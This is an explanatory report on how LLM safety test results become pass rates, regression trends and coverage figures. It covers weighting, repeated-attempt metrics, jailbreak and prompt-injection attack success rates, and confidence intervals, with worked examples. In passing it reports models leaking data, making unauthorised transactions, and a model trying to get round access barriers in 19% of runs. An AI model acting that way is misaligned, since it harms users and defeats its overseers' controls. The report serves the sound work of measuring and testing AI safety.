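# Pass Rates, Regression Trends and Coverage in LLM Safety Testing: What They Show and What They Hide

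## How safety tests become pass rates, trends and coverage figures

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce text that their developers have tried to prevent, such as instructions for a crime or encouragement to self-harm. Safety testing is the deliberate search for such responses, usually before a developer releases a model. Testers send the model a prepared set of prompts, mark each response as acceptable or unacceptable, and count the marks. Testing every new version with thousands of prompts produces far more text than the people deciding on a release will read, so they see summaries instead. These commonly include the share of tests that the latest version passed, the change since earlier versions, and the number of tests in each category of risk.

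### From a prompt to a cell in a table

The basic unit is the test case, a prompt or scenario paired with a rule for deciding whether the model's behaviour is acceptable. For example, a user might write that he wants to read his wife's messages and ask how to hide tracking software on her phone. The rule might be that a response fails if it helps him install or hide the software, and passes if it declines or offers only lawful help, such as advice on raising his suspicions with her. A suite is the full set of test cases a team runs on a model.

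The team sends the prompt to the model and stores the response. The result can depend on whether the team tests the model alone or with the safeguards that often surround it in a public chatbot, such as separate programs that block certain requests. Developers describe this choice in a system card, a published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. For the tests of forbidden content in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the company ran the model without the outer safeguards to check the model's own behaviour, so some of the failures in those tests would never reach a user.

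A judge, which may be a person, a program or a model, then marks each response as pass or fail. This mark is called a verdict. People could mark a few dozen responses, but developers normally use software to mark thousands. OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), a web page of test results, describes an automatic grader that uses two metrics. The first, "not_unsafe", records whether the model avoided output that OpenAI's policies forbid, and the second, "not_overrefuse", records whether it complied with a harmless request. The second is needed because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the first.

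The team has also assigned the test case to a category in a taxonomy, a list of types of risk or attack. The tracking-software prompt would probably fall under "nonviolent illicit behavior", one of eight categories in the main safety table of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Instant card. In the simplest case, the team then divides the number of passes in the category by the number of verdicts. The table lists 0.957 for this category, a pass rate of 95.7%. That figure omits the details of the prompts and responses, so readers can't tell whether the remaining 4.3% were full sets of instructions or borderline hints.

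### Who uses the results

Companies use the figures when deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI describes its published tests as one part of its decision making about safety and deployment. When it announced plans to make its Safety and Security Committee an independent board committee, it committed the company's leadership to briefing the committee on safety evaluations for major releases.

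A test result can also lead a developer to change a model before release. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, had early access to GPT-6.2 Astra in the autumn of 2026. One of its benchmarks asks a model to help get past the checks that screen orders for synthetic DNA. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), earlier pre-release models had refused every such request even with OpenAI's biological classifiers switched off. The first variant of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested this way refused 2.1%. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated configurations on 6 November. The updated variant refused every request, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the weakness was in one layer of protection. That layer was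 still worth repairing because attackers may find a way past the classifiers and some trusted customers use the model without them.

Outsiders rely mostly on the system card. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, worked through OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) under headings that ran from biological threats to jailbreaks, and tried to skip whatever looked exactly as expected. This is a sensible way to read a long document, but it depends on what the developer has included. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* likewise pointed out, when the hub opened, that OpenAI both runs the tests and chooses which results to share.

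### The three summaries

The latest pass rate is the share of the newest version's verdicts that are passes. It measures how often that version behaved acceptably on this suite, and it does not carry over directly to everyday use. OpenAI built the main test set for GPT-5.5 Instant around conversations that its existing models had not yet handled well, and it warns in the card that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The model's score of 0.703 on gore therefore does not mean that three in ten ordinary conversations touching on gore go wrong.

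A regression trend compares a model's newest results with those of an earlier version, the baseline, to show whether the model has become less safe, and where. Regression here means a decline in safety from one version to a later one, not the statistical technique. The GPT-5.5 Instant card lists results for four versions, with an asterisk on each change since GPT-5.3 Instant that OpenAI found statistically significant. Scores fell in six of the eight categories, but only gore and sexual content have an asterisk.

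Coverage by category is the summary that outsiders are least likely to get. Coverage is the share of a stated set of risks, attacks or situations that a suite tests. Teams commonly report it as a count of test cases in each category, to show which risks they tested and how heavily. OpenAI's table for GPT-5.5 Instant gives no such counts. In that table, the score for hate fell by 7.7 percentage points without an asterisk, while the score for sexual content fell by 5.1 points with one. A smaller number of prompts on hate could explain why the larger drop has no asterisk, but readers can't check this from the table.

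This report uses an invented suite of 400 test cases to show how the summaries fit together and for most of the calculations in later sections. The suite has five risk categories, labelled A to E. Two versions of a model each respond once to every test case, and the same judge marks all the responses.

| Category | Test cases | Version 1 passes | Version 1 pass rate | Version 2 passes | Version 2 pass rate |
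|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 190 | 95.0% | 196 | 98.0% |
| B | 100 | 95 | 95.0% | 98 | 98.0% |
| C | 60 | 57 | 95.0% | 58 | 96.7% |
| D | 30 | 29 | 96.7% | 24 | 80.0% |
| E | 10 | 10 | 100% | 10 | 100% |
| Total | 400 | 381 | 95.25% | 386 | 96.5% |

The latest pass rate is 96.5%, and the overall trend is a rise of 1.25 percentage points from the baseline, version 1. The coverage figures are the test case counts in the second column, which range from 200 in A to 10 in E. Version 2 passes five more test cases than version 1 overall but five fewer in category D, where the pass rate drops from 96.7% to 80%. A manager who saw only the total would miss that drop and conclude that version 2 is slightly safer.

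### Why passing differs from passing a software test

Much of this vocabulary comes from software engineering, and the expectations that come with it do not quite fit LLM safety testing. A programmer might test that a function for adding numbers returns 4 when given 2 and 2. The same code will return the same answer tomorrow, and checking the answer requires no judgement. If the test passes, the programmer can usually regard that case as settled until someone changes the code.

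A language model can refuse a prompt on one run and respond with instructions on the next, because the software normally picks each piece of text partly at random. OpenAI notes alongside its scores that evaluations "are subject to some variation". The judge also has to interpret free text, and can pass a harmful response or fail a harmless one.

Some users also try to make the model fail. They write jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its safety training, and if one wording doesn't work they try another. Ordinary software faces the same problem where security is at stake. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests that simulated such users with attackers that probe the model and adjust their strategy over several turns. OpenAI scored the results against an attempt budget, the number of tries an attacker gets. With a budget of ten, the model succeeds only if it avoids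 unsafe assistance in all ten attacks, which is much stronger evidence than one pass on one prompt.

OpenAI uses regression testing, a practice from software engineering, to check that GPT-6 Astra withstands jailbreaks that testers found in earlier rounds. This is useful against attacks already in circulation, but it cannot rule out that a new one would succeed.

### How the summaries came to be published

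OpenAI's publications since early 2025 show how these tables took their present form. In its GPT-4.5 system card of February 2025, OpenAI already used an automatic grader with the two metrics described above, and compared GPT-4.5 with the earlier models GPT-4o and o1. Such a system card records results at launch. On 14 May 2025 the company opened the safety evaluations hub, where it planned to keep sharing results and readers could compare its models on a chosen test. The hub had four groups of tests: disallowed content, jailbreaks, hallucinations (factual errors) and the instruction hierarchy (the order of priority a model should follow when instructions conflict). Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* presented the launch as a response to claims that the company was not taking safety seriously. OpenAI described the contents as a subset of its tests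 and a "snapshot".

The tests soon needed replacing. OpenAI reported in the GPT-5 system card that its recent models scored almost perfectly on the standard test set for disallowed content, so the set no longer gave a useful signal of small changes, a condition known as saturation. An addendum in October 2025 introduced new test sets. It also compared the 15 August version of ChatGPT's default model with the version launched on 3 October, a kind of comparison that a launch report cannot contain. Both versions were called GPT-5 Instant, so users would have had little reason to suspect that the model had changed.

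In 2026 OpenAI became more careful in its cards about what the figures mean. In the GPT-5.4 Thinking card, published in March, it piloted estimates of how often safety-relevant behaviour occurs in conversations that resemble ordinary traffic, alongside its tests on deliberately hard prompts. The GPT-5.5 Instant card, published in May, included marks for statistical significance. The GPT-6 Astra card, published in September, had a new main metric, the "safe completion rate", which covers a model's actions as well as its words. OpenAI also added 95% confidence intervals to one set of jailbreak results. These are ranges computed so that, over repeated samples, 95% of them would contain the true value. Figures can now change after publication too. Nineteen days after the Astra card came out, OpenAI corrected its scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the test.

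It is unclear whether OpenAI still maintains the 2025 hub. OpenAI updated the page at least once, because *OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub*, an outside tutorial that was online by February 2026, lists a test set missing from the original text. OpenAI (2025) still linked to the hub in an October overview of its safety work, but there is no known update from 2026 or notice of closure. The company has evidently shifted its effort to a second site with a similar name, OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, which collects the system cards. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to company web pages, holds copies of OpenAI's main safety page from August and September 2026, and both direct readers to this newer site. The newer site is active. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update of 7 October, has sections on challenging prompts, jailbreaks and prompt injection (malicious instructions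 hidden in material that a model reads). The GPT-6.2 card followed on 17 November, and by 24 November the site also listed a card for GPT-6 Cyber.

The move makes trends harder to follow. The hub was meant to keep results for many models in one place, whereas each card compares a new model with a few predecessors that OpenAI has selected. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI advises against combining figures from different cards into a longer series, because its policies, graders and test sets change over time. The scores a card gives for an older model may also differ from that model's scores at launch, since OpenAI takes them from its latest version.

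## How many verdicts become one pass rate

A team has to make several choices before it can divide passes by verdicts, and different choices can lead to opposite conclusions. In the invented suite of 400 test cases, changing only the weight given to each category can reverse which of versions 1 and 2 looks safer.

### Averaging over tests or over categories

Every test case counts equally in version 2's total pass rate of 96.5%, so a category's weight depends on its size. Category A has half of the weight, and category D has 7.5%. A team could instead average the five categories' pass rates, which would give each category a weight of 20%.

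| Method | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over tests | 95.25% | 96.5% | +1.25 points |
| Equal-weight average over categories | 96.3% | 94.5% | −1.8 points |

Both rows are calculated from the same verdicts. With equal weights, the fall in D lowers the average by 3.3 points, while the gains in A, B and C raise it by only 1.5.

Neither method is right in general. Averaging over tests makes sense if the team chose the number of test cases in each category to match the category's importance. If A has 200 test cases only because prompts for A were easy to write, the overall pass rate depends on that accident. Equal weighting, however, makes small categories very influential. One extra failure among the ten test cases in E would lower the equal-weight average by two points, while one in A would lower it by a tenth of a point.

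Published results show the same effect. *DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev et al., 2026) tested 14 models as agents, systems that act through tools such as email. Its 35 scenarios cover eight domains, with three to seven in each. When the agents worked without an active user, attacks succeeded in 26.9% of all trials, but the plain average of the eight domain rates is 22.3%. The pooled rate is higher largely because the domain with the most scenarios, in which an attacker plants instructions in a mailbox, also had the highest attack success rate, at 61%.

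A team can avoid choosing between the two averages by giving each category the same number of test cases. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) has 24 harmful requests for each of 11 hazards, so the two averages are equal. Rare and common hazards then count equally, even if the team would weight them differently.

Whichever average a team uses, some categories will be worse than the overall rate. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in realistic workplace applications and found misaligned outcomes, such as disclosing data, in 3.4% of cases overall. The rate for unauthorised transactions was 6.8%. Adding a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation cut the overall rate to 3.0%, but the rate for data exfiltration rose from 4.3% to 4.5%.

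The pass rate also depends on what is counted. For its simulated conversations about mental health, OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that comply with policy. A conversation with one harmful message among twenty would score 95% on that measure but would fail if OpenAI counted whole conversations. Aleksandrov and colleagues use a stricter rule, under which an agent passes a scenario only if it satisfies every check. An agent that correctly withholds a refund but leaks the customer's data therefore fails.

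### Weighting by severity

A plain pass rate gives every failure the same weight. In the invented suite, version 1 fails 19 test cases, one of them in D, and version 2 fails 14, six of them in D. Suppose failures in D are more dangerous, and each counts as w ordinary failures. Version 1 then has a weighted total of 18 + w, and version 2 has 8 + 6w. The totals are equal when w is 2. If a failure in D is more than twice as bad as a failure elsewhere, version 2 is therefore worse on this suite, despite its higher pass rate.

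The value of w is a judgement about harm, so it can't be calculated from the test results. Teams often use a cut-off instead of explicit weights. When OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Astra working on OpenAI employees' coding tasks, it counted flags for misaligned behaviour at severity level 3 or above, and found about 53% fewer than for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a count leaves out trivial lapses but gives a level 3 incident the same weight as the worst one.

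Each verdict can also depend on a cut-off. Under the standard that Maple and colleagues used, the judge gives a response two scores from 0 to 2, one for how far it treats a harmful act as acceptable and one for how much practical help it gives. For most hazards, the response fails if either score is 2. A response that offers general background on a crime therefore passes, as a refusal does. Recording both scores with the verdict would let a team notice a model drifting from refusals towards borderline answers while its pass rate stayed the same.

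### One attempt or many

The invented suite gives the model one attempt at each test case, but a user who wants a harmful answer can ask again.

Let p be the probability that the model fails on a given prompt in one attempt. It withstands that attempt with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent and p stays the same, it withstands k of them with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one failure is therefore

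1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 1%, this comes to 9.6% for ten attempts and 63% for 100. A model that looks nearly perfect when tested once per prompt will therefore probably fail at least once if someone tries 100 times.

The formula applies to a single prompt. For a whole suite, evaluators have to apply it to each prompt and average the results, as Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. Putting the suite's average failure rate into the formula can give a badly wrong result, because the correct figure depends on how the failures are spread across prompts. The table below shows three ways of spreading failures across 100 harmful goals, each with an average failure rate of 1% per attempt.

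| Spread of failure chances | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 goals at 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| Ten goals at 10%, the rest at zero | 1% | 6.5% | 10% |
| One goal at 100%, the rest at zero | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Each figure is the expected share of goals on which the model fails at least once. A test with one attempt per goal can't distinguish these models, although the first is far more vulnerable to a persistent attacker.

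Real failures cluster in particular scenarios. Aleksandrov and colleagues ran each scenario five times and calculated pass^k, the probability that the agent passes all of k independent trials. If an agent passed c of n trials of a scenario, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k trials from the c passes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. An agent with four passes in five trials scores 0.8 for k = 1, 0.6 for k = 2 and zero for k = 5. In the runs where they varied the randomness of a simulated user, average pass^k across scenarios fell from 0.722 for one trial to 0.596 for five. If every scenario had carried the same risk of failure, it would have fallen to about 0.20. The agents were mostly failing the same scenarios repeatedly and passing the others consistently.

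Pass^k, the probability that all k tries succeed, is easy to confuse with pass@k, which researchers who test coding ability use for the probability that at least one does. A model that succeeds 90% of the time has a pass@5 of 99.999% and a pass^5 of 59%. Pass^k is the relevant measure of a model's reliability in safety testing, where one lapse may be enough to cause harm. If "success" means a successful attack, as in an attack success rate, the relevant measure is instead pass@k, the probability that at least one attack succeeds.

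OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card uses both kinds of measure. For indirect prompt injection, where the malicious instructions are in material such as a web page, it reports the defender's average success rate, 99.79%. For jailbreaks over several turns, it reports worst-case defender success, the all-or-nothing score over n attempts described earlier. Pass^k also requires success on every attempt, but Aleksandrov and colleagues reran fixed scenarios, whereas OpenAI's attackers adapt as they go.

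A model can have an average pass rate close to 100% and still pose a noticeable risk over several attempts. Gray Swan, a company that builds automated attacks for testing AI systems, also measured Astra's resistance to indirect prompt injection. OpenAI reports an estimated attack success rate of 8.5% for Astra over 15 attempts per scenario, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests used different attacks, so the number of attempts explains only part of the contrast with 99.79%. Still, a company that plans to let an agent read thousands of untrusted web pages should care more about the success rate over many attempts.

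Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) applied the all-or-nothing rule to the attacker, counting a jailbreak as successful only if the judge marked it harmful in every one of k evaluations. Raising k from one to ten lowered attack success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. Their measure is useful for testing whether an attack works reliably. It would be a poor measure of danger where a single harmful answer is enough to cause harm, since an attack that works three times in ten would count as a failure.

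### Estimating many attempts from a few

Running each of several hundred prompts 1,000 times is expensive, so researchers try to predict the result from a smaller sample. The obvious method, estimating p for each prompt and putting it into the formula, can underestimate the risk when failures are rare. Suppose a model fails on a prompt once in 1,000 attempts on average. A team that makes 100 attempts will probably see no failures, estimate p as zero and predict no failures in 1,000 attempts, although the chance of at least one is 63%.

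*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows with simulations that this shortcut is biased and uses an unbiased alternative. If c of n recorded attempts succeeded, one calculates the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The method only works when n is at least k, so it can't predict the result of 1,000 attempts from 100.

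Extending a curve fitted to the early results is also unreliable. Kazdan and colleagues point out that the trend over the first few attempts may come from a part of the curve that later fades, so a different trend determines the result at large k. They recommend modelling how the chance of success varies between prompts, and drawing more of the sample from the prompts where successes are rarest.

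Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, developed a method of this type called SABER. It has three steps. The tester makes n attempts on every harmful request and records how many succeed. The tester then fits a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities between zero and one, to describe how the chance of success varies from request to request. The fit allows for the fact that a request with no successes in a small sample may still have a chance above zero. Finally, the tester extrapolates to a larger number of attempts, N. Writing ASR@N for the share of requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds, the version of the formula that usually worked best is

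ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

α comes from the fitted curve and depends on how many requests have a success chance near zero. For one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, which randomly changed the spelling of requests, the fitted α was 0.37. If such an attack succeeded on 75% of requests after 100 attempts, the remaining 25% would shrink by a factor of 10^0.37, or about 2.3, by the thousandth attempt, giving a predicted attack success rate of about 89%.

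To check the method, Feng and colleagues made 10,000 attempts on each of 159 requests for every combination of three attacks, two models and two judges. Using samples of 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted the rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The shortcut with estimated values of p had an average error of 12.04 points. SABER's largest error was an underestimate of about six points.

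These results are good, but they depend on assumptions that a tester should check. SABER treats attempts on a request as independent, with a fixed chance of success. Kazdan and colleagues make the same assumption and note that it excludes attackers who learn from earlier responses. A person who rewrites a request after each refusal may need far fewer attempts than the formula implies. The beta distribution passed the researchers' test of fit in nine of the 12 combinations. In the other three, too many requests had success chances near zero or one. The models were also fairly easy to break by current standards, since at least 72% of requests succeeded within 1,000 attempts in every combination. It is not yet known whether SABER is as accurate for a model that nearly always resists.

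The experiments also cast doubt on any ranking based on one attempt. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the spelling attack succeeded less often than a rival attack on the first attempt, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A developer who tested with only one attempt could therefore prepare for the wrong threat.

### When attack success rates can be compared

Since the rate depends so heavily on the number of attempts, two published rates may measure different things under the same name. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the underlying quantities be worth comparing. The paper gives the example of a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, a flaw that a larger sample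 would not fix. The second, measurement validity, requires that each rate validly measure the quantity it stands for.

Their main example of incoherence comes from an earlier study of Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. That study reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own attack, which varied the settings used to generate responses, and 0.31 for an established attack that adds an optimised string of characters to the prompt. The new attack generated 392 responses per prompt, eight from each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one. The established attack had only one response per prompt. With 392 tries, even a prompt with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once about 98% of the time. The difference between 0.89 and 0.31 is therefore not evidence that the new attack is better, though it might be.

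Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much of the advantage came from repetition. They ran 100 harmful prompts on two Llama 2 models, drawing 49 responses to each prompt under each of the 49 settings. The success rate for a single response stayed near 0.2 under almost all settings, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 responses rose as the settings made the output more random. More randomness lowered the chance of success on many prompts but raised it on others from almost zero to slightly more, which can be enough for a success in 49 tries. As in the table of 100 goals above, the same average can come with very different exposure to repeated attempts.

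They also took 160 prompts from a large comparison of 17 jailbreak methods and sent them to the smaller Llama 2 model without any jailbreak. With highly random sampling, 83% of the prompts produced at least one response judged harmful within 50 tries. The best jailbreak in the original comparison reached 88% with about 50 tries, and most of the others were below 60%. The judges were not identical, so the five-point difference is only a rough guide. Even so, anyone who claims that a sophisticated attack works should first show that it beats sending the same prompt 50 times without a jailbreak.

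Measurements can be invalid even when the attempt budgets match. Some of those 160 prompts were hardly harmful, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten prompts on political activities and found one whose answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven borderline cases and two that were clearly acceptable. A high "attack success rate" on such prompts may only show that the model answers reasonable questions. Judges that make more errors on one model than on another can also distort a comparison.

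*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies and found that organisations differ in their attempt budgets, judges and assumptions about attackers, which makes it difficult to compare models. It calls for researchers to specify attempt budgets in advance. This is sound advice because the ranking of two attacks or two models can change with the budget, so a team that sets the budget after seeing the results can choose one that gives the ranking it prefers.

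### Which prompts the rate describes

A pass rate applies only to the prompts in the suite and others like them. OpenAI's main test of harmful content for GPT-6 Astra, the Production Benchmarks, consists of deliberately hard conversations, as it did for GPT-5.5 Instant, so its scores don't show how often the model passes in ordinary use. Estimating that would require knowing how common the hard cases are. Suppose a model fails on 30% of a hard set. If one in 10,000 conversations is like those in the set, they account for three failures in every 100,000 conversations; if one in 100 is, they account for 300. The model may also fail in easier conversations, which the hard set doesn't measure.

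A team that wants a rate for ordinary use has to test a sample of ordinary use. OpenAI came closer to this when it simulated Astra's coding work, drawing on more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff, and found that misaligned behaviour was very rare. In an evaluation that repeatedly presented the model with access errors and similar barriers, Astra tried to get round them in 19% of runs. Both results can be accurate. The simulation is the better guide to how often OpenAI's staff will meet a problem, while the barrier test is the better guide to what the model tends to do when blocked. Neither gives a rate for the public, whose requests differ from those of OpenAI's engineers.

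### Why failure rates say more near 100%

On OpenAI's internal tests of indirect prompt injection, the average rate of resisting attacks rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra. The failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, so failures became about 18 times rarer. The same gain of 3.56 percentage points from a starting rate of 50% would have cut failures by only 7%.

Reports may give the same result as either the attacker's success rate or the defender's. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gave Sol's attack success rate as 3.77%, and the later Astra card gave the defender's success rate as 96.23%. A reader who compared the two figures without noticing the switch could make a serious mistake.

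An 18-fold reduction on one test doesn't imply an 18-fold reduction elsewhere. In Gray Swan's test, which allowed 15 attempts per scenario, the attack success rate fell by a factor of about three, from 27.0% to 8.5%. Different attempt budgets may explain some of the gap between the two results. Another possible reason is that OpenAI uses GPT-Red, its automated attacker, both to train its models and to run the internal tests, and a model may improve most against the kind of attack it was trained on. The outside result is therefore the safer guide to how the models will handle unfamiliar attacks, though it also shows a large improvement.

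### Comparing ordinary requests with attacks

A failure rate under attack is hard to interpret without knowing how the model handles the same requests in plain form. Maple and colleagues built their benchmark around this comparison. They sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first in plain form and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe responses was 11.08% for the plain requests and 18.65% under attack. They call the difference, 7.57 percentage points, the Resilience Gap.

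Comparing unsafe rates on plain requests with those under jailbreak attack shows where the attacks made a difference. The rate rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crimes but fell from 20.31% to 17.67% for sexual content. The two hazards look almost equally risky under attack, but a developer would need different remedies for them. The models nearly always refused plain requests about violent crime, so jailbreaks caused most of the failures there, whereas plain requests for sexual content were already a problem. The absolute rates are rough because the automated judge made frequent errors.

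A difference between smaller and larger models is also hidden by the average gap. The three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points, which implies that the mean for the five larger ones was close to zero. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses to jailbreaks than to plain requests. Maple and colleagues could not determine why. These models may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused, which would be a sign of good safety training, but they may instead have failed to understand the rewritten requests or given disguised answers that the judge did not decode.

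A small gap doesn't guarantee safety either. A model that gave unsafe responses to half of all requests, attacked or not, would have a gap of zero, so readers need both rates as well as the gap. The benchmark also grades models from "Poor" to "Excellent". The top grade requires an unsafe rate of at most 0.1%, but the others depend on the ratio of the model's unsafe rate to that of a reference model. "Good" means between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate, which could be a high rate if the reference model is weak.

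### Counting needless refusals

A model can improve on every measure discussed so far by refusing more, so a refusal rate on harmful prompts should be reported with a measure of needless refusals, such as OpenAI's "not_overrefuse" metric. Maple and colleagues note that developers may train a model to reject anything that resembles a jailbreak, even when the underlying request is harmless. Such a model would do well on the paper's benchmark but refuse a novelist who wanted help with role-play.

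The harmless prompts behind the companion rate should be borderline cases, because few models refuse obviously harmless requests. OpenAI tests models with legitimate requests on sensitive or easily misread topics, and looks for unnecessary or judgemental caveats as well as outright refusals. It plots the result against the rate of safe responses to harmful requests. OpenAI reports that Astra is a Pareto improvement on the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 models, meaning it did better on one measure without doing worse on the other.

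When neither model is better on both measures, the choice depends on how many requests of each kind the model will receive. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and model X refuses 99% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, while model Y refuses 97% and 0.5%. Out of a million requests, X would comply with 10 harmful ones and refuse about 50,000 harmless ones, while Y would comply with 30 and refuse about 5,000. Y is surely the better product if the harmful requests are for insulting jokes, but if they are for help with biological weapons, 20 more harmful answers could outweigh 45,000 needless refusals.

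## How far chance can move a pass rate

Version 2 of the invented model passed 386 of 400 test cases. The count would probably differ a little if the team ran the same suite again, and it could differ more if the team had written 400 other prompts about the same risks. A confidence interval indicates how large such differences are likely to be. It allows only for chance, so the true rate can still fall well outside it if the judge is unreliable or the suite is unrepresentative.

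### Prompts and responses as sources of chance

A pass rate depends partly on which prompts a team happens to choose. Any set of ten prompts about stalking will include some that the model handles well and leave out others that it handles badly. The model's response to the same prompt can also differ from run to run.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two mathematically. He treats the prompts in a suite as a random draw from a much larger population of possible prompts. Let x be the model's long-run pass rate on a prompt, and σ² the variance of its score on that prompt from one response to the next. With n prompts and K responses to each, the variance of the overall pass rate is

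[Var(x) + E(σ²)/K] / n

where E(σ²) is the average of σ² over prompts. Extra responses shrink only the second term, while extra prompts shrink both.

How much a team gains from repeating a test therefore depends on how the failures are spread across the goals. In the earlier example of 100 harmful goals, if every goal carries the same 1% risk, all the variance comes from the model's responses, and ten responses per goal would cut the typical error by about two thirds. If the model always fails on one goal and never on the others, all the variance comes from the choice of goals, and repeating the test gains nothing. With one response per goal, the total variance is the same in both cases, so the error estimated from a single run includes both kinds of chance.

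Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choice of text is, to remove variation between responses, unless the team wants to study the model at that temperature. Lowering it changes the behaviour being tested and can turn variation between responses into variation between prompts, which repetition can't reduce. In a safety test, it could also hide failures that users would still encounter. A prompt that fails one time in ten at the normal setting may pass every time at temperature zero.

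### How much safety results vary between runs

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that start the software's random draws). A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label across the 20 responses.

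Even at temperature zero, 5% to 12% of the prompts changed label between seeds. Larsen attributes this to small numerical differences in the hardware's calculations and to inconsistency in the judge. The unstable prompts were concentrated in a few subjects. Larsen counts a prompt as stable if at least 16 of its 20 labels agree. On Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the copyright prompts fell below that threshold, but none of the 15 self-harm prompts did. A team with a limited budget could therefore save its repeat runs for borderline subjects.

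Changes in individual verdicts partly cancel out in a pass rate, because some prompts switch from pass to fail while others switch the other way, but the rate can still move noticeably. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) repeated a jailbreak test of 100 prompts with five seeds on each of six models, and the standard deviation between runs reached 4.8 percentage points. Independent responses to 100 fixed prompts can produce a standard deviation of at most five points, but each run also repeated the search for attack strings, which adds variation. Monteuuis and colleagues used only ten prompts and found that attack success rates varied by up to 20 points between seeds in most of their configurations.

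Chance in training can also move a pass rate. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, studied models after fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. They measured the share of 440 harmful requests from a public benchmark that each model fulfilled. When they ran the test five times on the same model, the share varied, generally more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. They then repeated the fine-tuning with five different seeds, keeping the data and settings the same. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with about a billion parameters fulfilled 73% of the requests after one training run and 82% after another.

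A confidence interval for either of those models would describe only that model, so it would leave out the variation between training runs. The interval is enough for a developer deciding whether to release the model, but a researcher who wants to claim that a training method makes models less safe needs several training runs.

### From a standard error to an interval

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one. For a pass rate p̂ from n independent test cases with one response each, it is

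√[p̂(1 − p̂)/n]

For 386 passes out of 400, the standard error is 0.92 percentage points. The simplest 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate, from 94.7% to 98.3%. Statisticians call this the normal interval because it assumes errors follow the bell-shaped normal distribution.

The Wilson interval uses the same distribution more carefully. It asks, for every possible true rate p, whether the measured rate is within 1.96 standard errors of p, and calculates the standard error from p instead of from the measured rate. The interval consists of all the values of p that meet this condition. Solving for its ends gives

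[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. The table compares the two intervals for version 2.

| Category | Passes | Pass rate | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 196 of 200 | 98.0% | 96.1% to 99.9% | 95.0% to 99.2% |
| B | 98 of 100 | 98.0% | 95.3% to 100.7% | 93.0% to 99.4% |
| C | 58 of 60 | 96.7% | 92.1% to 101.2% | 88.6% to 99.1% |
| D | 24 of 30 | 80.0% | 65.7% to 94.3% | 62.7% to 90.5% |
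| E | 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% to 100% | 72.2% to 100% |
| Total | 386 of 400 | 96.5% | 94.7% to 98.3% | 94.2% to 97.9% |

The normal interval goes above 100% in B and C. In E it has zero width, which would mean that ten passes are enough to prove the model can never fail. Both faults come from estimating the spread from the measured rate and placing it evenly on either side. A sample that happens to have no failures gives a spread of zero. Even placement fails near 100% because a model that scores 98% could easily have a true pass rate five points lower, but not five points higher.

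The Wilson interval for D is nearly 28 points wide, so the team knows only roughly how often version 2 fails there. Even so, the whole interval is below the one for A, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two categories. Checking whether the pass rate on D has fallen since version 1 requires a paired test, because both versions answered the same prompts.

### The dispute over small samples

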